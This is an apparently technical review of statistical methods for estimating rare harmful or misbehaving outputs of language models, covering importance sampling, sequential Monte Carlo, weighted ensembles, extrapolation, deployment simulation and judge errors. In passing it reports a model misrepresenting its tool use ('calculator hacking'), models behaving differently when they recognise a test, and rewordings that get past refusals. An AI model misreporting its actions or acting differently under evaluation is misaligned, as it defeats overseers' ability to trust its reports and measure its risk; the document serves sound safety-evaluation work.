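In this test, training a copy saves computation only for events rarer than roughly 1 in 20,000. For the most common event, plain sampling takes about a sixtieth of the computation that training a copy does. When the three words could come in any order, the copy had to cover every order, which limited the largest saving in samples to 196-fold, or 11-fold when training is counted. For single tokens in the same range of probabilities, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 responses, compared with 350 for GPT-2 Small, possibly because Gemma-2's vocabulary is five times larger.

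The 800-fold saving from training a copy and the 20-fold saving from shifting activations aren't directly comparable, because they were measured on events of different rarity. The number of plain samples needed grows in proportion to 1/μ, so any proposal that keeps its accuracy will show a larger saving on rarer events. Angell and colleagues worked mostly at rates of 1 in 10,000 and above, with full responses and a judge. Yang and colleagues worked down to 1 in a billion, with at most 50 tokens and events that a program can check. They did not run Angell and colleagues' method, because it needs harmful examples that would be almost impossible to collect at such rates. Instead, they tested two simpler alterations of their own, trained in the same way as the copy. One added a fixed vector to the activations, and the other added a fixed amount to each token's score. In tests on single tokens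 in 50-token responses, the trained copy kept more of its advantage than either alteration when they demanded higher accuracy. More flexible proposals may therefore be worth the extra effort for long responses.

For conditioned prompts, training time also depends on the number of prompts in the scenario. Yang and colleagues train a separate copy for each event and prompt, which takes about 45 minutes on Gemma-2 even for responses of 10 tokens. A scenario with 100 prompts and ten behaviours would need 1,000 copies, which would take about a month to train on one processor. Angell and colleagues avoid this by using a single proposal for all requests, but a setting that suits most requests may have a much larger χ² on the rest.

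## Reaching a rare condition in stages

An altered model has to reach the rare behaviour in one jump, so building one takes a good idea of where the behaviour lies. Another family of methods gets there gradually, through a series of conditions that are each only moderately rare once the previous one holds:

P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(event | last stage)

A probability of 1 in a million is the product of six factors of 1 in 10, one for each stage. If an evaluator could draw 1,000 independent samples at every stage, each factor would have a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. These add up to 0.054 over six stages, so the relative error of the product would be √0.054, or about 23%. With 6,000 samples drawn without stages, the expected number of hits would be 0.006 and the relative error roughly 1,300%. Reaching 1 in a billion would take three more stages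 and raise the staged estimate's error to 28%.

The evaluator cannot draw independent samples from the later stages. About 100 of the first 1,000 samples meet the first condition, and the evaluator has to fill the next stage by copying those 100 and changing the copies, which still resemble the originals. If 1,000 such samples give only as much information as 250 independent ones, each stage after the first adds 0.036 to the squared relative error instead of 0.009, and the overall error rises to about 43%. The 100 samples may also contain no examples of a whole kind of failure. Later stages can then find it only if a series of small changes happens to produce it. Otherwise the estimate leaves it out, and the evaluator cannot tell from the data that it is missing.

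### Weighting, resampling and continuing

*Sequential Monte Carlo* uses positions in the response as its stages. It generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to drop some that look unpromising and copy those that look promising. This is the particle filter that weather forecasters use, with partial responses as the particles.

This example uses four partial answers to a question about a drug dose, each with a weight of 0.25. Each answer also has a score, which estimates the chance that it will end in a dangerous dose. The scores are much higher than they would be for a rare behaviour, which keeps the example small.

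| Partial response | Score | Share of total score | Expected copies | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60% | 2.4 | 0.104 |
| B | 0.2 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.313 |
| C | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| D | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.625 |

1. **Weighting.** The algorithm scores the four responses and works out each one's share of the total.
2. **Resampling.** It draws four times with replacement, using those shares as probabilities. Suppose it draws A three times and B once. Each copy gets its parent's weight divided by the parent's expected number of copies, which is 0.25/2.4 = 0.104 for A.
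3. **Continuing.** The model carries on writing from each copy with fresh random draws, so the three copies of A end differently. If two of them contain a dangerous dose and the copy of B doesn't, the estimate is 2 × 0.104 = 0.21.

If the scores are accurate, the right answer for these four openings is their average, 0.25. A receives 2.4 copies on average, each with a weight of 0.25/2.4, so its expected total weight is still 0.25. This is why the estimate is correct on average. C and D disappeared in this run, but in runs where they survive, their copies carry more weight.

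With more pauses, the algorithm repeats these steps and multiplies the average weights from all the stages. The weight at each pause is the new score divided by the previous one, and at the end the judge's label replaces the new score. In the example, the two averages are 0.25 and 0.83, and their product is again 0.21.

### Learning what to keep

Many behaviours show only in the finished response, so the scores have to look ahead. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained *twist functions* for this purpose. The ideal twist is the probability that a partial response will end up showing the behaviour, which is also what the potentials in exact averaging try to guess. It equals the average of the ideal twists one token later:

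ψ(text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far) · ψ(text so far + next token)

Computing the ideal twist exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. For an empty response, the ideal twist equals the rate the evaluator wants to know.

A learned twist can also guide token sampling. The sampler multiplies each token's probability by the twist of the resulting text and rescales, and the weights correct for this change. With perfect twists, every sample would have the same weight and the estimate would have no error. Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased whatever the twists are, so inaccurate twists only add variance.

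Good twist functions are hardest to learn where they would help most. Yang and colleagues point out that training a twist for a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, and finding those is already a rare-event problem. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* describes the same difficulty with targets that the base model rarely produces. It proposes retraining the base model in rounds on its own output, so that the target gradually becomes less rare.

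### Shared ancestors

In the example with four partial answers, the effective sample size (ESS) was 2.4 out of 4 before resampling. The algorithm's running weights already include the score as part of the target, so resampling makes these weights equal and resets the ESS to 4, even though three of the four responses now have the same opening.

Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, calculated how much diversity this hides. If N responses have equal weights and the algorithm draws N times with replacement, the expected share that leaves any descendants is

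1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ

For 16 responses this is 64%, so about six of the 16 disappear purely by chance, and the ESS is 16 before and after.

Unequal weights make the loss larger. Ahmadi and colleagues measured this loss on school mathematics problems with two diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions a block at a time instead of writing from left to right. By the end of a run, the 16 responses descended from an average of 5.2 starting points in LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 in Dream-7B.

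Sixteen responses with a common ancestor give an evaluator little more than one sample of the opening. If the opening determines whether the model refuses, the judge's sixteen labels are mostly redundant, and a standard error that treats them as independent will be far too small. The spread between complete, independent runs is a safer measure of uncertainty.

Better resampling rules lose fewer lineages. Ahmadi and colleagues used one called Chopthin, which keeps responses with moderate weights, splits those with large weights into copies and randomly removes some of those with small weights. The largest weight it returns is at most 5.8 times the smallest, which keeps the ESS at or above half the sample size. They combined it with a floor that raises any weight below a sixteenth of the largest to that level. On LLaDA-1.5, the number of surviving lineages rose from 5.2 to 10.0.

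Chopthin leaves an estimate unbiased, but the floor does not. With 16 responses, those whose weights the floor has raised can hold up to 48% of the total weight at one pause, although the shares in the reported runs were about a tenth of that. The bias matters little for mathematics problems, where one correct answer is enough, but it would distort an estimated misbehaviour rate. An evaluator can use Chopthin without the floor. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) instead restores diversity by proposing changes to the copies after resampling and accepting or rejecting them with the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

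ESS is still useful during a run. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* finds that a low minimum ESS strongly predicts failure on reasoning problems, while the choice of resampling rule makes little difference. An evaluator should therefore record the lowest value reached before any resampling, because the final value may be high even after a collapse.

### Weighted ensembles

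The weighted-ensemble method of Liu and colleagues does not need a trained twist. At each pause, it sorts the partial responses into groups and gives every occupied group about the same number of places, regardless of the group's weight. It fills these places by drawing from the group's members in proportion to their weights, then divides the group's total weight equally among the copies. A small group therefore *splits* into several copies per member, and a crowded group *merges* into fewer copies than it had members.

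Suppose 1,000 partial responses each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising. The promising group and the ordinary group each get 500 places. Each copy in the ordinary group weighs 0.99/500 = 0.00198, and each copy in the promising group weighs 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If 5% of the promising copies turn out toxic and none of the ordinary ones do, the method finds 25 toxic responses and estimates a rate of 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005. Without splitting, the ten promising partial responses would have produced 0.5 toxic responses on average.

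The grouping can't bias the result. Consider a response with weight w in a group with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to it with probability w/W, and each copy weighs W/n, so its expected total weight is

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

Its copies then continue under the original model, so the expected weight of every possible ending is unchanged too. This holds for any grouping, including a random one or one that changes between pauses.

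The grouping does affect the variance. For large samples, Liu and colleagues show that each group at each pause contributes

(probability of the group)² / (its share of the places) × (U + V)

to the variance, before division by the number of responses. V measures how much the members differ in their chances of ending up toxic, and U how much those chances will still change before the next pause. A good grouping therefore puts responses with similar prospects together. Copying also has limits. The 500 promising copies above descend from only ten openings, and another run might start with seven or thirteen, which would move the estimate by 30% however many copies the method made.

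Early in a response, there is little text on which to base a toxicity score. Liu and colleagues therefore group partial responses by the model's internal activations first and switch to the score later. This requires access to the activations. With a closed model, an evaluator could still group by score alone, provided the interface lets them continue partial responses.

### Equal budgets on stories and harmful requests

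Liu and colleagues used the story about the girl and the cabinet to compare their method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' altered models. They report results over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The reference rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Spread between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Value of one sample in plain samples |
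|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.0 |

The bottom row shows whichever of the three combined groupings in the main comparison had the average closest to the reference. Its error was only 1.0%, but that was mostly luck, because an average over 40 runs with this spread has a standard error of 26% of the reference rate. The reference is based on 13 toxic stories, so it has a relative error of about 28% itself. Given these errors, the averages of all four methods are compatible with the reference and with one another.

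An evaluator would normally have one run, not 40, and the standard deviation of a single run is larger than the rate it estimates. The last column compares each method's variance with that of plain sampling. Liu and colleagues report this figure for their method, and the same formula gives the values for the other two. Only the combined grouping has a lower variance than plain sampling, by a factor of two. The staged runs return zero far less often, since about 84% of plain runs of this size would contain no toxic story, but many of their estimates are too low and a few are far too high.

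The test on harmful requests used Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs per method and 1,024 samples per run. The table shows how far each method's average was from a reference based on 10,000 plain samples. The bottom row shows the standard error expected from five plain runs of the same size.

| | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 2.59% | 3.79% | 0.25% |
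| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| Angell and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 129% |
| Weighted ensemble, harmfulness score | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 14% | 16% | 26% |
| Plain sampling (expected) | 9% | 7% | 28% |

The combined grouping was the most accurate of the four methods in every category, but plain sampling should be at least as accurate for the two more common behaviours. Staging seems to improve on plain sampling only for illegal goods, where the combined grouping's estimates varied between runs by 27% of the reference rate, compared with an expected 62% for plain sampling. The 27% figure comes from only five runs, which are too few to measure the variation well.

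The rival methods also performed suspiciously badly. A proposal should produce the behaviour more often than the original model does, but for disinformation and hate, both methods produced harmful responses less often than the original model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how either method performs when well tuned.

The weighted ensemble has a more convincing advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes after sampling. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues reused the old samples after lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. The two proposal-based methods gave estimates that were far too low for the wider definition, and their errors rose from 3–8% to around 60%. The combined groupings had errors of 1–2%. A proposal trained for one kind of toxic story rarely produces the milder stories that the new definition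 includes. The weighted ensemble always samples from the original model, and many of its samples are ordinary or only mildly toxic.

### Stages in the space of prompts

When the prompt is what varies, rising severity thresholds can serve as stages. RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, uses *subset simulation*, an older technique from engineering, to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long or repetitive response. Subset simulation has to make small changes to a prompt while keeping track of the prompt distribution, which is hard with ordinary text. RareTrap therefore generates its prompts artificially:

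1. Draw 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Use fixed random rotations to turn them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" model represents its tokens.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token and join the 40 tokens into a text.

A slight change in the 200 numbers changes few tokens or none, so the algorithm can move gradually through the prompts. It starts by sending 1,000 random prompts to the tested model and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. The length of the shortest of those responses becomes the first threshold. The algorithm then makes 900 new prompts from the 100 it kept by repeated small changes, rejecting any change that makes the response shorter than the threshold. It keeps the top tenth again and repeats the process until the threshold reaches the target length.

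For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. The three completed stages each contribute a factor of 0.1, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of plain samples would contain about 1.2 hits on average, for a relative error of 90%. The staged estimate would have a relative error of 17% if its samples were independent, but they aren't, because each new set grows from 100 prompts.

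Eshra and colleagues checked four cases with five runs each. In every case, the average estimate fell inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only within the range these checks cover. They also warn that ties, such as many responses with exactly the same length, can bias the estimates, and their method doesn't correct for this.

The artificial prompts are a bigger limitation for anyone interested in real users. With one surrogate, the rate of overlong responses among ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the surrogate, and with it the prompt distribution, moved the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B from 0.9% to 55%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the estimate partly reflects the filter. Comparing models on a fixed set of strange prompts may be useful, but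 it doesn't give the rate for nurses asking about medication. Estimating that rate would require small changes that turn one realistic prompt from a nurse into another and preserve how common each kind of prompt is.

### Rewriting whole responses

Cutting a text at a random point and letting the model write the rest again is one way to make such changes in ordinary language. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* applies this to responses, using a Markov chain that favours high values of some score s. The chain samples from a tilted distribution proportional to

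p(x) · exp( b · s(x) )

where b sets the strength of the tilt. If a rewrite raises the score, the chain accepts it. If it lowers the score by an amount d, the chain accepts it with probability exp(−b · d), which is about 14% for b = 1 and a drop of two points. The model's own probabilities cancel for responses of fixed length, so the method needs only the text. It could in principle work on a closed model that can continue a partial response.

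Each stage is a tilt at one of ten strengths in either direction. Neighbouring strengths produce overlapping ranges of scores, and these overlaps show how common each range is relative to the next, in a chain that leads back to a set of plain samples. An estimator called MBAR combines all the samples by treating them as draws from one mixture, as in umbrella sampling, and solving for the unknown scaling constants.

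The test measured how often 100-token stories from TinyStories-8M were far too hard for children to read. Each approach generated about 400 million tokens. The chains reached scores well beyond those in 4.2 million plain samples and gave probability estimates orders of magnitude lower. They also found odd failures, such as a story that degenerates into repetitions of "ru" but still has a fairly high probability under the model.

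The rarest scores had no independent reference, so the only evidence for their accuracy comes from checks within the analysis. The analysis drops the first tenth of each chain and all samples from any tilt that fails a convergence test. Even so, doubling the chain length changed some of the estimates for the rarest scores by nearly 100%. The paper concludes that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which seems fair if the chains have found all the important kinds of text.

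Yang and colleagues found that the chains may not do so. They tried the method on events whose probabilities they had measured separately, and it produced no hits for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the small changes, which rarely reach isolated groups of responses. A readability score can guide the chain step by step because a slightly harder story is often one rewrite away from an easier one, but a response containing one particular rare word may have no such neighbours. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but they had reliable reference values, which the original test lacked.

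### Moving through activations instead of text

Activations vary continuously, so they are easy to change in small steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses such steps to estimate how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's top choice. Each stage sets a threshold on that token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, and the event occurs when this difference reaches zero. At each stage, the method discards the activations below the threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies with a gradient-guided Markov chain that keeps them close to typical activations.

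This *multilevel splitting* needs a formula for how common each activation is. The method fits the formula to activations from ordinary prompts, using a Student-t distribution because it has heavier tails than a normal one. In tuning, versions with a normal distribution had a median loss about five times higher. The fit is least certain in the far tail, where the rare events are, and it leaves out some dependence between the activations. The chain may also reach activations that no prompt can produce.

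These errors differ from ordinary sampling noise. They varied widely from token to token, but estimates for the same token varied little between runs, so repeating a run would give nearly the same wrong answer. The paper traces some of the worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail rather than to chains that were too short. Nobody has shown that the fitted distribution is adequate for models larger than the tiny ones tested.

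### Extrapolating along a path of models

A set of intermediate models can also lead back from a tampered model to the original. At each token, the evaluator mixes the two models' logits, the raw scores from which they compute probabilities:

mixed logits = α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (tampered logits)

Setting α = 0 gives the tampered model, which misbehaves often, and α = 1 gives the original. The evaluator measures the rate of misbehaviour at values of α where it is still common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimate for the original model is about 1 in 3,200.

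In an experiment from May 2026, two researchers did this with Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the tendency to refuse removed. They took harmful requests that the original model had never complied with in 100 attempts, and tried to distinguish those that got at least one compliant response in 100,000 attempts from those that got none. Extrapolation performed as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many samples, and better than importance sampling.

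The figure of 30 is for ranking requests, and a method that estimated every rate at a tenth of its true value could still rank them perfectly. In addition, the importance sampling in this test drew samples only from the fully tampered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the proposal close to the target.

More fundamentally, the method gives up unbiasedness and instead assumes that the line stays straight all the way to the original model. The researchers observed roughly straight lines, but no theorem guarantees them. The example with two bad responses shows how the assumption can fail. The original model produces A and B with probability 0.00005 each, while the tampered model produces A with probability 0.499 and B with probability 0.001. If each response is a single token, the mixed models misbehave at rates of 0.078, 0.0073 and 0.00072 for α = 0.25, 0.5 and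 0.75. The logarithms of these rates lie almost exactly on a line, but extending it to the original model predicts a rate of 0.00007, when the true rate is 0.0001. Nearly all the misbehaviour along the fitted part of the path is A, so the line mostly describes how A becomes rarer.

If the original model produced B nine times as often as A, the prediction could be several times too low, and more samples would only make the evaluator more confident in it. Importance sampling from the mixed model at α = 0.5 would give the right answer on average, and in the original example its variance would be about a twelfth that of plain sampling.

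## Errors that reweighting does not correct

Importance weights correct only for the difference between the distribution that supplied the samples and the evaluator's chosen target. If real users send different prompts from those in the target distribution, if tools behave differently in the test than in real use, or if the judge mislabels responses, the estimate converges to the wrong value. The effective sample size (ESS) doesn't show these errors, and neither do repeated runs, because every run contains the same errors.

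### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, uses no weights, so apart from sampling noise its errors come from these other causes. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool results, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same grader labelled real traffic to measure the actual rates. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

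The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where a category's real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold between releases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13. Three of its six misses were ties, because its prompts produced no extremist content with either model.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, but for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much better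 guess. Sampling noise can't explain the miss, because 200,000 simulated replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate but only three or four at the forecast rate.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and on conversations from GPT-5.2's. A faithful simulation would reproduce the real rates in the first run, so any difference from those rates comes from the simulated environment. Any difference between the two runs comes from the change in prompts, since everything else is the same. If only the prompts had changed, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Most of the worst errors came from the environment, and the researchers mainly suspect a difference between their software for sampling replies and the software used in production.

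An evaluator could in principle reweight old prompts to resemble new ones, but in this study that would have removed only the smaller part of the worst errors. Reweighting prompts cannot correct a reply that the model would not have given with its real tools.

Tools are a particular problem for agents, since letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, then asked a third model to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. At first the simulated session passed as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. Misbehaviour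 rates in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works than the third model's failure to tell the sessions apart.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with 99–100% of items from conventional evaluations. An evaluator who has a language model write conversations with nurses may therefore measure how the tested model behaves when it recognises a test, rather than how it behaves with nurses. Weighting those conversations by profession or topic would not correct this error.

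Outside researchers rarely have access to recent traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for such old data, though the test used OpenAI's models on conversations with earlier OpenAI models. Reweighting WildChat to resemble current traffic might improve the estimates, but an outsider would need to know what current traffic looks like.

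Even the developer's own target distribution changes over time. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. An estimate with a 5% standard error for last month's traffic may be much less accurate for this month's.

### One scenario, many wordings

Evaluators often test how a model handles a request by writing it once and sampling many responses. This can be badly misleading, because the harmless rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested often shifted the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

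Some of the original estimates were too small to trust, so plain sampling is more convincing. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful response, compared with 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. An average user would see a smaller difference, but a user who keeps rephrasing a refused request may well find one of these wordings.

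The rate for a scenario is an average over all the ways people phrase it, and a few wordings can account for most of that average. Suppose 1% of wordings have a misbehaviour rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero, so the scenario's rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who tests 25 wordings has a 78% chance of missing all the risky ones, and would then estimate a rate of zero even if importance sampling measured each wording perfectly. Testing 1,000 wordings with one response each would do better, with a 63% chance of finding at least one bad response. Methods that estimate one prompt very precisely are therefore most useful when the product sends a fixed prompt, or when they need little enough compute to run on hundreds of prompts.

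### From a sample of prompts to the worst prompt

Sometimes the evaluator wants the risk from the worst prompt the model will ever receive, which is probably not in the test set. Jones and colleagues estimate it with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima:

1. Measure the probability p of the behaviour for each of, say, 1,000 test prompts.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
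3. Take the ten highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts at or above each one. For many distributions, these points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as 1 in 100,000.

For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. Under a straight-line extrapolation, it shrinks by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1 in 60, although the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 would typically reach only about 1 in 10,000.

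Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been very far off. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

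In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence. Computing it takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt and checked each for a keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

That result may be too favourable, because sampling noise can look like a tail of prompts with high rates. If 10,000 prompts all had a true rate of 1%, and the evaluator sampled 100 responses to each, the ten highest measured rates would all be 5% or more. A line fitted to those rates would predict still higher rates in a larger set of prompts, and measuring that set in the same way would seem to confirm the prediction. More precise estimates for each prompt would reduce this problem, and Angell and colleagues offer their estimates for this purpose.

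Their own forecast fits no curve. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 0.1% of test prompts exceed the threshold τ, the chance that at least one of n = 1,000 new prompts will exceed it is 63%. Angell and colleagues pooled their 7,725 rewordings, used a random 30% to forecast the other 70%, and found that the forecast agreed well with the results. This was a fairly easy test, since rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both parts. The formula also forecasts zero whenever no test prompt exceeds τ, however large n is.

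Combining this formula with importance weights can make the forecast depend on a single conversation. In the log with ten shifted attributes, a conversation with eight of those attributes has a weight of about 600, so it represents 0.6% of the target. If it were the only conversation above the threshold, it would raise the forecast for 1,000 new prompts from zero to more than 99%.

Both methods assume that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Evaluators therefore learn little about the worst prompt from nurses by forecasting from a general log, unless they first select nurses' prompts or weight the log toward them.

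### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose a behaviour has a true rate θ of 1 in 10,000. The judge catches 90% of cases (its sensitivity, r) and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses (its false-positive rate, f). The share of responses it flags is

rθ + f(1 − θ) = 0.00009 + 0.00100 = 0.00109

If a behaviour occurs in one response in 10,000, a judge that misses one case in ten and wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand will produce an estimate about 11 times the true rate. Only 8% of the responses it flags will be real cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relative bias for rare content as roughly f/θ − (1 − r + f), where θ is the true rate, r is the share of real cases the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. The relative bias in this example is 9.9, and almost all of it comes from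 f/θ. For rare behaviours, false flags at this rate therefore bias the estimate much more than the missed cases do.

Judge errors bias estimates upwards for rare behaviours and downwards for common ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

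If the evaluator knows both error rates, solving the equation for θ removes the bias:

θ = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and estimates r and f from a set of responses with trusted labels. In the example, the estimator returns exactly 1 in 10,000, but it is very sensitive to f. If f is estimated as 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the corrected rate is about 2 in 10,000, and if it is estimated as 0.0011, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating f to within 10% requires about 100 false positives, so someone would have to label about 100,000 harmless responses by hand.

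Checking only the samples that the judge flags takes much less work. Out of 100,000 plain samples, the judge would flag about 109, of which nine would be real cases. Reading those 109 removes all the false positives and leaves only the one real case in ten that the judge missed uncounted.

Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't work if the judge misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of agents that carry out transactions for users, and found a sensitivity of about 20%. If such a judge reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's false-positive rate. In one test the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate. Importance weighting can't recover it either, because when every label is zero, the weighted estimate is also zero.

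Importance sampling changes how the judge's mistakes affect the estimate. Suppose the tampered model misbehaves half the time, the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the experiment uses 100 samples. A real case of misbehavior has a weight of 0.0002, while a harmless response has a weight of 1.9998. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces no false positives in 95% of such experiments, and the estimate is about right. In the other 5%, a single false positive adds 0.02 to the estimate, making it about 200 times too high. The average estimate over many experiments is 0.0011, the same as with plain sampling.

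More samples make a typical estimate worse here, because they make at least one false positive more likely. This kind of error is easy to detect because one response has nearly all the weight, which reduces the effective sample size (ESS) among the flagged responses from about 50 to about 1. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* uses a similar diagnostic to mark estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted positives. Reading those few responses by hand would usually be enough to identify the error.

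A proposal can also make the judge less reliable by producing odd text. A strongly altered model may ramble, switch languages, or agree to help and then write nonsense, and a judge developed on ordinary responses may mislabel such responses. This is presumably one reason Angell and colleagues required a minimum coherence score before counting a response as sycophantic or made up. Yang and colleagues describe a related danger, in which the proposal learns to trigger the event through text very unnatural for the original model and neglects the natural ways of reaching it.

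The weights partly solve this problem, because text that the original model would hardly ever write gets a tiny weight, so mislabelling it has little effect on the estimate. But the estimate can still be wrong if the evaluator corrects it using the judge's error rates on the altered model's responses. Suppose the judge catches 95% of fluent harmful responses and 50% of garbled ones, and that half the harmful responses from the altered model are garbled, compared with 2% of those from the original model. A hand-labelled sample from the altered model would give a sensitivity of 72.5%, but the sensitivity for the original model is 94%. Correcting with the lower figure would make the estimate about 30% too high. The evaluator should therefore apply the importance weights to the hand-labelled sample as well.

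### When the probabilities are missing

To calculate a weight, an evaluator needs the response's probability under both the target and the proposal, but many commercial models return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations, which requires access to its parameters. They suggest that future proposals might work with less access. Even then, the interface would have to let the evaluator get the target's probability for a text that another model wrote.

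Hidden reasoning causes a further problem. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it:

p(answer) = Σ p(reasoning) · p(answer | reasoning)

Angell and colleagues avoid this sum by weighting the reasoning and the answer together, which requires the token probabilities of both. An outsider who sees only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, can compute neither the joint weight nor the sum. Hidden reasoning can also make the judge less accurate. When the graders in the WildChat test could not see the model's reasoning, the average error for deception and similar categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but there were so few categories that the difference could be due to chance.

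Weighting the prompts avoids both difficulties. If the target model answers each prompt, its response probabilities appear in both the target and the proposal, so they cancel. An evaluator can therefore reweight a log by profession or topic and test a completely closed model on it. This helps with rare scenarios but not with behaviours that are rare within them.

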